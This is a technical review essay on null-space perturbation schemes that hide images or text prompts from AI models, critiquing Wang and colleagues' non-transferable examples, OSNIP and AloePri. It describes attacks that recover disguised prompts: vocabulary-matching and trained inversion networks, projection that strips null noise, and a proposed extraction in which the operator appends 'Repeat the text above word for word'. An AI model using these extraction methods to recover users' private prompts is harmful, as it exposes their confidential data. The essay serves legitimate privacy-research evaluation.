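The attacker was a network that estimated the radius of gyration, which measures how widely the atoms are spread. Its error on unaltered molecules was 0.032 ångströms, so rotation made the estimate only slightly worse. The added error comes from the attacking network, because rotation doesn't change the radius, and anyone can calculate it directly from the coordinates. The noise hid the molecule's shape, but it caused an error in the predicted energy about ten times the whole range of energies in the data.

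Rotating a molecule preserves every bond length and angle, so it hides only the molecule's orientation. Null fibres that contain only rotations therefore can't hide a molecule's structure, however large they are. Anyone who uses null fibres to protect data has to choose transformations that change the sensitive information.

### How to judge concealment

Researchers can measure concealment by computing similarity scores, asking people what they see, or giving the disguised images to other models. The table shows what each group did.

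| Work | Similarity scores | Test with people | Test with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SSIM and LPIPS | None reported | None reported |
| Li and Short | None reported | None reported; example pictures | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | None reported | None reported; example pictures | None reported |
| Bradshaw | Correlation | None reported; example pictures | One for digits, one for molecules |

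Similarity scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure how much an image has changed, and an image can change a lot and still be recognisable. One common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), equals -10 log₁₀(MSE) decibels for pixel values between 0 and 1, so lower values mean more distortion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 20 decibels. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 gives 14 decibels, a much stronger distortion by this measure, yet anyone can still recognise the picture. SSIM and LPIPS are less affected by changes in brightness, but they can rank two disguises in opposite orders, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

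To show that people can't recognise an image, it should be tested on people who haven't seen the original. They should name the object or choose it from a list. With ten equally common classes, guesses would be right 10% of the time on average, and usually between 6% and 14% of the time in a test with 200 answers. The same people should also classify some undisguised images, because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and can be hard to recognise anyway. Participants should be free to shrink or blur the images, since this may remove much of a null perturbation.

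The question put to viewers has to test what the method is meant to hide. A disguise may stop people from identifying a person in a photograph while leaving it obvious that the photograph shows a face. Li and Short's combined images are meant to conceal that there is a hidden image at all, so viewers should say both what they see and whether they notice anything suspicious.

Tests with other models are cheaper than tests with people, and they are also directly relevant if an opponent might use such a model. Bradshaw's attacking model, which reached 54% accuracy, was trained only on undistorted digits. An opponent who knows the method can distort labelled digits in the same way and train a model on those, which would probably raise the accuracy.

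## Making an image usable by only one model

Bradshaw's masked digits often stayed readable to a second network. Wang and colleagues aim to prevent this with non-transferable examples, which are images meant to keep working for one authorised model and be useless to every other. *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) similarly alters training data so that only networks chosen in advance can learn from it, whereas non-transferable examples are meant to work against models that have already been trained.

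### The goal and the secrets

The formal goal is that the authorised model loses at most ρ of its accuracy on protected images, while every other model trained for the task scores at least γ lower than the authorised model. No method can meet this goal literally for a useful γ, because a copy of the authorised model with one weight changed by a billionth counts as another model and would be just as accurate on protected images. The practical question is how much another model's weights must differ from the authorised model's for its accuracy to fall by γ.

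The owner keeps the chosen directions and threshold secret, though the method can be public. Attackers may run or retrain any model except the authorised one, so that model's weights must stay secret too. The five ImageNet networks in the tests are all public, so an attacker could download the authorised model if a real deployment used one of them.

A company would therefore have to hide its model from the public while showing part of it to the people who send it images, or to a third party they trust. Wang and colleagues argue that existing rules support such access, citing the EU's AI Act, American guidance for banks and European data protection law. But the data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which is much less than a right to see the weights.

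The paper presents the method as a way to enforce purpose limitation, the rule that people may use data only for its declared purpose. The method restricts which model can read an image, but that model's operator can still use the output for anything. It also deliberately makes the image unreadable to people. This suits automatic moderation or document processing, where the owner can keep the original for human review. It doesn't help artists who want to show paintings in public without having their style copied, although style copying is one of the harms the paper mentions.

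### Making a protected image

The owner decomposes the matrix that the authorised model's first layer applies to each patch and keeps the k low-sensitivity directions, using a threshold τ of 0.0001 in the experiments. For each image, a vector z of k random numbers sets how much of each direction goes into the perturbation δ. The owner then scales δ and adds it to the image. The decomposition is done once per model and took at most 0.15 seconds. Protecting an image took about 0.11 milliseconds.

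For a vision transformer, the owner adds the same δ to every patch, so a 224 by 224 image for ViT-Base gets the same 16 by 16 tile 196 times. The threshold may leave few tiles to choose from, since Liu, Singh and colleagues found only two null directions in a ViT-Base with this patch size. If only two qualify, every perturbation for that model is a mixture of the same two tiles.

ResNet-50 and MambaVision cut the image into overlapping patches, so a perturbation that is safe for each patch isn't necessarily safe for the whole image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the current version of their paper and say that the guarantee applies exactly to "the local form used for authorized evaluation". This suggests that the authorised ResNet-50 may have received separately perturbed patches instead of a single image. If so, its accuracy wasn't measured on an image that anyone could release.

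### Results on five image networks

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, three vision transformers (ViT-Base, DeiT-Base and SwinV2-Tiny) and MambaVision-Tiny. They made each network the authorised model in turn and had the other four classify the images protected for it. The perturbations had a nominal strength of 20 dB PSNR. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

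| Authorised model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, protected | Best other model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, protected | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 0.1 |
| ViT-Base | 98.8 | 98.7 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 96.1 | 88.4 | 20.6 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 12.9 |
| DeiT-Base | 96.1 | 96.1 | 9.8 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| MambaVision-Tiny | 96.9 | 94.5 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 5.8 |

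For images protected for ResNet-50, ρ is 0.1 points and γ is 80.1 points on ImageNet against these four opponents. ResNet-50's accuracy was still 80.2% at 0 dB, where the perturbation is ten times as large. Networks with the authorised model's design but different weights did little better than networks with other designs.

Of the models tested, SwinV2 lost the most accuracy, and its images were the ones other models could still classify the most. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way SwinV2 merges patches and say that slightly adjusting the directions recovers the lost accuracy. A simpler explanation may be that SwinV2-Tiny's first layer has no null directions at all, since it turns each patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels, or 48 numbers, into 96 numbers.

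### Pictures with questions, skin lesions and text

The method also worked on a pair of models that answer questions about pictures. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the authorised InternVL3-1B scored 72.7% on clean pictures and 72.6% on protected ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. Qwen's accuracy fell least on questions about attributes, from 81.3% to 29.2%, and most on questions about details of single objects, from 84.9% to 12.8%. A model can guess some answers from the wording of the question, so Qwen's remaining accuracy doesn't show that it could still get information from the protected pictures. Wang and colleagues report MMBench scores only for this pair, and only with InternVL3 as the authorised model.

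The medical test is hard to interpret. A ViT fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions scored 99.2% with and without protection, while an unauthorised ResNet-50 scored 0.0% on the protected images. More than 80% of the test images are positives, so a model that always answered "positive" would have scored over 80%. If there were only two classes, an attacker could get every answer right by reversing the ResNet-50's answers.

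For text, Wang and colleagues perturb the vectors that enter the first attention block. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark, four of which are in the next table. The table's scores for guessing assume that Wang and colleagues used GLUE's standard measures.

| Task | Score for guessing | BERT: clean / authorised / unauthorised | RoBERTa: clean / authorised / unauthorised |
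|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | About 50 | 91.6 / 89.6 / 50.9 | 94.5 / 94.6 / 49.1 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | About 33 | 83.4 / 82.9 / 31.8 | 87.7 / 87.5 / 35.4 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0 | 54.2 / 54.5 / 33.4 | 53.8 / 55.5 / 37.1 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0 | 87.1 / 86.9 / 60.2 | 87.5 / 87.2 / 63.5 |

The authorised models lost at most two points on any of the seven tasks. The unauthorised models fell to chance level on SST-2 and MNLI, but kept between 60% and 75% of their scores on CoLA and STS-B. The protection is therefore much less complete for text than for images.

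The text results also need a control without perturbation. The owner would release vectors instead of words, and different language models represent the same word by different vectors. An unauthorised model would therefore do badly on vectors made for another model, even without added noise.

### Differential privacy and encryption

Wang and colleagues compare their method with differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption, but they say the three are not directly comparable because they solve different problems.

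Differential privacy, as used in this comparison, protects a model's training examples. It doesn't stop another model from reading an image released later. Training ResNet-50 with differential privacy lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 59.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 63.1% on ImageNet. These losses come from protecting the training data, so they aren't evidence that non-transferable examples protect a new image with less loss of accuracy.

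Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Only someone with the key can read the input or the answer, and the protection rests on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. It is far slower than using non-transferable examples. One image took more than 30 minutes in Wang and colleagues' setup, so they instead quote a published accuracy of 87.8% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-20, a much smaller network. Non-transferable examples have no comparable proof of secrecy, and Wang and colleagues say that they use the word "ciphertext" only as an analogy.

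The closest comparison is with AlgoSpec, which replaces the authorised model's functions with polynomials to keep the model from being useful for other purposes. The approximation errors build up in large networks, and the accuracy of AlgoSpec's authorised models fell to 6.4% and 10.0% on CIFAR-10. This shows that AlgoSpec doesn't suit these networks, but outperforming it there is only weak evidence for the null-space method.

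### The missing noise control

A more useful baseline is ordinary noise of equal strength. If it also reduces the other four networks to guessing, their failure on protected images shows only that the perturbation was strong. The method's achievement would then be that the authorised model still works. Wang and colleagues compared against Gaussian noise when they tried to reconstruct protected images, but they report no accuracy figures for it.

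As a rough comparison, *HOLE* (2025), a study of how noise disturbs networks' internal features, reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is 20 dB if pixels run from 0 to 1. The noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 63.0%, but ViT-Base's only from 96.0% to 91.5%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ViT-Base scored 12.5% on images protected for ResNet-50.

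A repeated pattern may do more damage than independent noise, but the perturbations were probably also much stronger than 20 dB suggests. If the definition of strength is taken literally, it applies a peak value of 255 to inputs that are already normalised, which gives the perturbations a typical size of about 25. Most networks would fail on any noise of that size.

It is less surprising that the authorised ViT-Base still works on the perturbed image. A perturbation that typically changes each of a patch's 768 numbers by about 25 has a length of about 700. If every direction in it has a singular value of at most 0.0001, the layer's output for that patch changes by at most 0.07.

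Noise that strong would not fit in an ordinary image file. The owner would have to release the image as a list of unrestricted numbers or shrink the perturbation, and other models might still recognise the picture if the perturbation were smaller. Wang and colleagues varied the strength and found that unauthorised accuracy collapsed at around 20 to 25 dB by their measure. But they ran this test on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and the unauthorised model was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Such a model can't normally be tested on ImageNet. A better experiment would limit the perturbation to the pixel range, reduce it gradually, and plot the accuracy of all five networks alongside their accuracy under Gaussian noise of the same length.

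### What the theorems prove

The first theorem gives the owner the upper limit they need on the change in the authorised model's first-layer output. To extend it to the whole network, Wang and colleagues multiply the limit by the largest factor by which each later layer can stretch the change. For a transformer, they also multiply by the square root of the number of patches, which is 14 for 196 patches.

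A change of length b in the final scores can alter the difference between two scores by at most √2 × b, so the label can't change if the top score leads by more than that. If b is 0.1, any image with a lead of more than about 0.14 keeps its label. The later layers' stretching factors were measured on particular images, so they don't guarantee that every image will keep its label. The measurements are consistent with the stable accuracy. In ResNet-50, the change at the last point measured was 0.005 at 20 dB and 0.067 at 0 dB.

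The second theorem concerns other models. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, it was also an upper limit. That can't prove that other models fail, because a model whose output doesn't change at all satisfies it too. The current version has a lower limit instead:

‖W′δ‖ - ‖Wδ‖ ≥ cαsσ - τ√(kσ² + t).

W and W′ are the first-layer matrices of the authorised and unauthorised models, σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers in z, and s is the (k+1)th smallest singular value of W′. The number α, which measures misalignment, is 1 if at least one direction in the authorised model's low-sensitivity subspace lies entirely among the directions to which the unauthorised model is more sensitive, and 0 if no direction in that subspace has any component there. The limit holds with probability at least 1 - 2kσ⁴/t² - 0.8c, where t and c are positive numbers that the user chooses.

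In the three-pixel example, adding any multiple of v = (1, -1, 1) to an image leaves the original model's output unchanged. The unrelated model has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Here α is 0.94 and s is 1, so adding 0.1v must change the unrelated model's layer output by at least 0.16. The actual change is 0.2. For x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), this raises the total from 2.5 to 2.7, but the model's answer is still "bright".

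The difference between a changed output and a wrong answer also matters for real models. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), on protecting images from editing by image generators, recommends measuring protection on the task itself, because a change in a model's internal representation doesn't necessarily prevent misuse.

The lower limit can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose k is 83 and the user wants the limit to hold with a probability of 80%, with the 20% chance of failure divided equally between its two sources. Even if α is 1, the limit is then positive only when s is at least 89 times τ, or about 0.009. If the other model has the same singular values as the authorised one, s is the first of these values above τ, so the theorem guarantees nothing if any of them lies between τ and 89τ.

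High misalignment is also a weak condition, because α depends only on the most misaligned direction. Two models could share 82 of 83 low-sensitivity directions and still have an α of 1. Wang and colleagues say their experiments verify the condition, but the results they refer to are accuracies, not values of α.

To extend the lower limit to the final scores, the paper assumes that the other model's later layers don't shrink the difference too much. This is a strong assumption for networks with ReLUs and pooling, which discard information. In the paper's measurements of ResNet-50 at 20 dB, the change fell from 0.102 to 0.005 between the last two points. The evidence that other models fail therefore comes from the accuracy tests, not the theorem.

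### Cropping and compression

An attacker might try to remove the perturbation by cropping or compressing the image. Cropping shouldn't help much, because the perturbation covers the whole image. JPEG compression mainly discards weak, fine patterns, so a perturbation stronger than the image survives. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 images protected for ViT-Base, the unauthorised models still did no better than guessing after either change.

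The authorised model is more at risk because the perturbation has to stay in its low-sensitivity subspace. JPEG rounding moves the perturbation out of that subspace, which probably explains why the authorised ViT-Base lost about 30 points. Wang and colleagues say that common distortions leave the gap between authorised and unauthorised models intact, and a large gap does remain, but a loss of this size would make the service much less useful.

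The authorised ViT-Base stayed within one to three points of its clean accuracy after random crops of 10% to 40%, although cropping should also be a problem. The tile repeats every 16 pixels, in line with ViT-Base's patches. Removing 16 or 32 pixels from the left edge keeps the tiles and patches aligned, but removing five shifts the tile within every patch, and the shifted tile generally lies outside the low-sensitivity subspace. Resizing the cropped picture also distorts the tile.

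Wang and colleagues may have cropped along the patch boundaries, or blanked out part of the image without moving the rest. They may also have cropped before adding the perturbation, since they do their other preprocessing first. In any of these cases, the result would not apply to someone who crops a released image.

### Retrained models and other limits

An attacker can also train a model on protected images. Wang and colleagues gave this attacker the correct labels and as many protected training images as it needed. They protected CIFAR-10 images for ViT-Base and fine-tuned all five designs on them for three passes. The fine-tuned models reached accuracies of 10.3% to 11.2%, no better than guessing. Training a ViT-Base for 30 passes gave 10.7%, and a larger ViT gave 10.3%, while the authorised model scored 96.2%.

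The task may still be possible for an attacker despite these results. The authorised model is itself a ViT-Base that reads the protected images, so suitable weights exist for that design, and an attacker's network only has to learn to ignore the same few directions. The training may have failed because the attackers updated all their weights at a fairly high learning rate of 0.0005, on inputs that may have been many times larger than those the networks were built for. Wang and colleagues varied the length of training, the amount of data and the size of the model, but don't report trying other learning rates. Training the attackers with the same settings on clean images, and then on weaker perturbations, would show whether the protection or the training procedure caused the failure.

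Wang and colleagues also acknowledge limits to these results. An attacker who controls training could make a model insensitive to an estimate of the secret subspace and recover some accuracy. An attacker with such an estimate could also remove part of the perturbation directly, without access to the authorised model. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that detectors could learn to recognise or strip the perturbations if the owner keeps using the same directions. Heavy image processing, or new kinds of images that change how the early layers respond, could also weaken the method. Its guarantees mostly concern the first layers, and Wang and colleagues leave audio and video for future work.

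To let several models read an image, an owner can make a separate version for each one, and can cut off a client by no longer sending it new images. A single version for all of them requires directions that every authorised model nearly ignores, and each added model reduces the number of these. If two models each nearly ignored only two directions in a patch's 768-dimensional space, they would probably have none in common.

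## Hiding text prompts from the server that runs the language model

Non-transferable examples only work if the opponent lacks the authorised model's weights. When someone sends a prompt to a hosted language model, the opponent is the server's operator, who has all of those weights.

Text is also harder to perturb than an image. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a language model takes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, and a token can't be changed slightly. Replacing "diabetes" with "asthma", for example, changes the question. The perturbation therefore has to be applied to the embeddings, which are the vectors that a language model looks up in a table for each token as its first step. In Llama 3 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The user's computer can do this lookup itself, perturb the vectors and send them instead of the text. The vectors have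 to be perturbed because the operator has the same table and could match unchanged vectors to their tokens.

This arrangement requires the service to accept vectors and the user to have a copy of the table, which takes up about a gigabyte for Llama 3 8B. Each token then takes about 8 kilobytes to send instead of a few bytes.

*Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences* (Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) had already described a program trained to disguise embeddings. Of the two methods, only OSNIP, by Cao and colleagues, builds on null spaces.

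### Two conditions on the disguised vector

Let h be the original embedding, z the disguised one, and f(h) the model's next-token probabilities given h. The semantic null space of h contains every z for which f(z) differs from f(h) by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it would be the additive version of Bradshaw's null fibre. Like the null fibre, the semantic null space depends on the input, so each prompt needs its own perturbation.

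The second condition is that z must be nearly at right angles to h:

|cos(h, z)| ≤ ε, where cos(h, z) = h·z / (‖h‖‖z‖).

This is meant to stop the operator from finding the original token by searching the table for the most similar row. Cao and colleagues call the set of vectors that meet both conditions the "obfuscated semantic null space."

Making the altered embedding perpendicular to the original doesn't hide much by itself. In the three-pixel example, suppose x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is instead an embedding, so its numbers can take any value. Subtracting about 1.83 times v = (1, -1, 1) gives z = (-1.63, 2.33, -0.93), which is perpendicular to x, and the layer still returns (0.7, 1.4). A similarity search wouldn't match z to x, but anyone who knows W can compute the row part, (0, 0.7, 0.7), exactly as before.

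### The existence theorem

It isn't obvious that any vector meets both conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that one does if enough directions preserve the output. They consider all vectors of the same length as h and let α be the share of directions for which the output stays within the tolerance. For embeddings with d numbers, the theorem says that a suitable vector exists if

α > 2 exp(-(d - 2)ε²/2).

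The right-hand side is an upper limit on the share of directions that fail the right-angle condition. If α exceeds this limit, the output-preserving directions can't all fail that condition, so at least one meets both conditions.

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is -(4,094 × 0.01)/2 = -20.47, and the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. The limit is this small because a random direction in a space this large is nearly always almost perpendicular to h. The cosine between the two is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is extremely unusual.

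The theorem therefore requires α to exceed 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one direction in 390 million. Cao and colleagues never measured α, and it could easily be smaller. Suppose a direction had to meet 29 independent requirements to preserve the output, and half of all directions met each one. Then α would be 2⁻²⁹, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is too low. A prediction over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could well involve more than 29 requirements. To show by sampling, with 95% confidence, that α is below the limit, someone would have to run the model on more than a billion random directions and find none that preserved the output.

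The closest evidence in the paper suggests that α is small. On one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's internal states recovered from OSNIP's perturbation in the deeper layers, but random noise of the same length disrupted them permanently. So directions that preserve the output are probably rare, and finding them requires a search.

Suitable vectors could exist even if α were small, just as a plane has no volume in three-dimensional space but still contains infinitely many directions. Training gives better evidence that they exist, because it finds vectors that come close to meeting both conditions. The theorem also treats the prompt as a single vector, whereas a real prompt has one for each token and OSNIP changes them all at once.

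The theorem doesn't establish privacy either. Cao and colleagues start from a definition related to differential privacy, which limits how much an observer's view can differ between two similar inputs. But they apply the limit to the model's predictions. The operator also sees z, and they don't prove that z reveals little about h.

### Training the encryptor

Searching for a new z for every prompt would require gradients through the server's model each time. OSNIP's trusted third party instead trains the users' disguising program, a small network called the encryptor, in advance. The server's model stays frozen, but its operator has to supply gradients during training. The encryptor takes h and the user's secret key k and returns z. Its training minimises

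D(f(h) ‖ f(z)) + λ₁ max(0, |cos(h, z)| - ε) + λ₂ max(0, m - ‖z - z′‖).

The first two terms correspond to the two conditions. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it penalises changes to the model's predictions. The second penalises any cosine outside the permitted range. The third uses z′, the encryptor's output for the same h under a different random key, and penalises the encryptor if the two outputs are closer than a margin m. Without this term, the encryptor could learn to ignore the key.

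If λ₁ and λ₂ are large from the start, they can push z far from any input the model can handle before the encryptor has learned which directions are safe. The third party therefore raises them gradually over about the first 1,000 steps and lowers them whenever the first term gets too large.

The encryptor also rescales each disguised vector to the length of the original, because a change in length would upset the later attention layers. For example, if h = (3, 4) and the perturbation is (-11, 2), the sum is (-8, 6), which is twice as long as h. Halving it gives z = (-4, 3), which has the right length and is at right angles to h. (A program that always turned (a, b) into (-b, a) would give the same z. It would meet the right-angle condition perfectly, and anyone could reverse it.)

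### Accuracy on twelve benchmarks

Cao and colleagues trained encryptors for four open models on 65,000 texts, 80% general instructions and 20% science questions. Ten of their benchmarks measure accuracy: ARC-Easy, PIQA, MNLI, SST-2, WiC, HellaSwag, MMLU and the three rounds of ANLI. The other two are WikiText-2, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and CNN/DailyMail, which tests summaries of news articles. In the table, perplexity is the WikiText-2 score, and lower is better.

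| Model | Average accuracy, plain (%) | Average accuracy, protected (%) | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.3 | 48.0 | 8.63 | 11.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.7 | 58.8 | 9.63 | 12.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7 | 70.8 | 7.59 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 74.8 | 6.73 | 6.94 |

The two Qwen models work almost as well on protected prompts as on plain ones. The smaller Llama models keep their average accuracy, but their perplexity rises by 31%. Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy appears to improve only because its accuracy on SST-2, a film-review test, rose from 58.0% to 73.3%. Without that test, its average would have fallen by about a point. The method is supposed to leave the output unchanged, so a 15-point rise counts against it as much as a 15-point drop would.

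Summaries were about as close to the reference summaries as before, except on Llama-3.2-1B. Disguising a prompt took about a millisecond.

Three earlier methods, which replace words in the prompt with other words, did far worse, with average accuracies between 36% and 52% on Qwen3-32B. But they require much less from the server, because they send ordinary text and don't use gradients. One of them, InferDPT, also includes a step meant to repair the model's answer. With that step, its summaries scored slightly higher than OSNIP's on all four models.

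Cao and colleagues attribute the better results on larger models to a "dimensionality dividend", meaning that longer embeddings leave more room for harmless perturbations. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't specify how α changes with d. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B also both have embeddings of 5,120 numbers, so the difference between their results must have another cause.

### What the attacks recovered

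Cao and colleagues tested two attacks that the operator could run on logged vectors. The nearest-neighbour attack ranks every token in the vocabulary by its distance from the disguised vector and succeeds if the right one is among the ten nearest. It succeeded for none of the tokens on the Qwen models, 2.1% on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.6% on Llama-3.2-1B. The encryptor's second loss trains it to prevent this kind of match, and the test texts came from the same collection as most of the training texts.

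The vocabulary-matching attack uses the model's internal states instead. The attacker runs the model on the disguised prompt and records the state at some layer for each position. They then rebuild the prompt from left to right, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that produces the state most similar to the recorded one. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) explains that this works because different prompts hardly ever lead to the same state.

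This attack did much better. The ranges below cover the different layers that Cao and colleagues attacked. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "is".

| Model | All tokens recovered (%) | Recovered without stop words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19–50 | 6–18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24–45 | 8–16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13–39 | 5–14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19–48 | 7–18 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise the lower figures, which exclude stop words, on the grounds that stop words carry little meaning. But their list of stop words includes "not", "no", "he" and "she", which can matter a great deal in a medical question. An attacker who recovers 18% of the remaining words in a long prompt may also well learn what it is about.

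The result also undermines the idea that a low cosine is enough to hide a prompt. In a separate experiment with noise of varying strength, both attacks failed almost completely once the cosine fell below 0.3. Cao and colleagues describe cosines this low as typical of OSNIP's vectors, yet vocabulary matching recovered up to half of all tokens from OSNIP's output. This is probably because the model cancels OSNIP's perturbation but not ordinary noise. The cancellation keeps the answers accurate, but it would also help the attacker by making the internal states resemble those of the original prompt again.

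### How much depends on the key

The protection depends on both the key and the third loss, as Cao and colleagues showed by removing parts of the method in an ablation on Qwen3-32B. They gave the attacker the encryptor's weights. The attacker recovered 100% of the tokens when the encryptor had no key, and also when it had a key but was trained without the third loss, because it had learned to ignore the key. With the full method, the attacker recovered all the tokens with the right key and none with the wrong one.

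So the disguised vectors still contain the whole prompt, and only the key protects it. This conflicts with the claim that OSNIP withstands an operator with unlimited computing power, because that operator could try keys until readable text appeared.

A more realistic operator could train a network to undo the disguise for any key. With the encryptor's weights, they could create as much training data as they liked by disguising text under random keys. Cao and colleagues hope that the variety of keys will prevent this, but they tested only a mismatched key and did not test a network trained on many keys.

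Such networks have defeated similar schemes. In *DeepInvert*, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine methods of disguising text, though not OSNIP. One of these, TextObfuscator, reduced the nearest-neighbour attack to 0% on the RoBERTa model, but their trained network recovered 91.6% of the tokens. Another, ObfusLM, relies on a secret that stays with the user. Huang and colleagues invented seven secrets, trained their network on text disguised with each, and then adapted it to the victim's vectors without knowing what those vectors stood for. It recovered 73.5% of the tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. They found that methods that kept enough information for a model to write useful answers generally also kept enough for the attacker. Some methods with strong noise did protect simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

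The operator may also obtain examples made with the user's real key. In a conversation, each new prompt usually includes the earlier answers. If the user's computer disguises the whole conversation again, the operator receives disguised versions of text that the server generated. Nobody has tried this on OSNIP, but *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) describes a similar trained disguise for Qwen3.8-27B and reports an attack of this type. The attacker could choose some inputs and see their disguised versions, and then recovered every content token.

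### Asking the model to repeat the prompt

A much simpler attack may be possible. The operator could add an ordinary instruction, such as "Repeat the text above word for word", to a logged prompt and run the model. If the model responds to the disguised vectors as it does to the originals, it should print the prompt. The operator would need neither the key nor the encryptor, and could do this later without interfering with the user's session.

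Cao and colleagues don't test this, but their results make it plausible. When the model writes an answer, each new token enters the model as a normal embedding after the disguised prompt. The model can evidently handle that mixture, and adding an instruction produces the same kind of mixture. The model can also recover details from a disguised prompt. In one example, the user asks for a summary of an article about a dog that survived being buried. The answer gives the dog's name (Theia), age, breed and injuries, and the $10,000 that donors raised.

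The argument could still fail, because the encryptor's training compares the model's predictions only for the prompts in the training set. It doesn't require the model to treat the disguised prompt like the original when someone adds an instruction. A disguise could preserve a prompt's meaning but lose its exact wording.

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for that possibility in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*. To protect system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, they trained initially random vectors until the model answered as it did with the original instructions. Three types of attack, two of them with full access to the model and the vectors, recovered at most single words. But most of these prompts were short instructions such as "Reply with a pirate accent", and vectors can produce an accent without containing that sentence.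 A user who asks about a particular patient needs the model to receive the patient's details. OSNIP's encryptor also has to work for prompts it has never seen, so it can't replace each one with a specially trained substitute.

Even if the model fails to repeat the prompt exactly, the operator could ask it questions about the prompt, such as which illness it mentions. Researchers could easily test this directly by putting invented names and numbers into 1,000 prompts, disguising the prompts, adding a request to repeat or describe the text, and counting how many of the invented details appear in the output. They should run the same test on undisguised prompts for comparison, since models sometimes refuse or make mistakes anyway.

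Training the encryptor to prevent repetition would probably make it less useful. Someone who asks for corrections to a letter wants most of the letter back. The operator can then read most of the letter without an attack, because OSNIP disguises only the prompt and the server produces the answer as plain text. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* acknowledges that its own method has this limit, since the host can read any fact that the answer reveals. In *The Emperor's New Embeddings*, Fitzsimons (2026) objects more broadly to tools that disguise inputs but keep predictions accurate, calling their promise too good to be true and their measures of privacy poor.

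### Disguising the weights as well

If the repetition attack works, it is because the server runs the original model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) transforms the weights together with the data, so the server doesn't run the original model. As in the linear attack on NSmark, the change to the weights cancels the change to the data.

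In AloePri, the user secretly shuffles the vocabulary, so that the number for "diabetes" might stand for "window". The user rearranges the model's input and output tables to match, disguises the other weights with invertible matrices and a little random noise, and uploads the altered model to the server. The user then sends shuffled tokens and receives a shuffled answer that only they can decode. If the operator asked this model to repeat a prompt, the reply would be shuffled too.

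On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, AloePri lowered accuracy by 0% to 3.5%. Several attacks, including one that counts tokens to find common words, recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. Lin and colleagues also tested earlier methods that change only the data, including that of Roberts and colleagues. Several of these reduced the model's accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half of the tokens.

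AloePri's secrecy depends on how hard it is to work out the shuffling by comparing the altered weights with the originals. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which hides a model's internal vectors by rotating them, relies on a similar problem being hard and states that this provides no formal cryptographic guarantee. AloePri also requires the user to have the model's weights, so it doesn't work with closed models. Since each secret produces a different set of weights, users with different secrets can't share one copy of the model on the server.

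## Recovering the hidden input

A perturbation that hides an image must leave the image's row part intact, because the network can't give the right answer without it. Anyone who knows the first-layer weights can therefore compute the row part and discard the perturbation.

### Removing the noise by projection

To remove the noise, the opponent multiplies the protected image by A⁺A, which projects it onto the row space of A. Here A is the first-layer operator, and its pseudoinverse A⁺ maps the layer's output to the shortest input that produces it. The table shows the projection for three protected versions of the three-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where v = (1, -1, 1) is the null vector.

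| Protected image | Layer's output | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0.1v = (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | (0.7, 1.4) | (0, 0.7, 0.7) |
| x - 0.2v = (0, 0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 1.4) | (0, 0.7, 0.7) |
| x + 10v = (10.2, -9.5, 10.9) | (0.7, 1.4) | (0, 0.7, 0.7) |

Stronger noise doesn't help, because the projection completely removes null noise of any size. The opponent loses only the null part of the original image, and the effect of that loss depends on the network. Suppose a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and its contrast is spread evenly over all directions. The null space of the altered ResNets contains a sixth of the dimensions, so the projected image would have a PSNR of about 20 dB. People can normally still recognise a photograph at that level.

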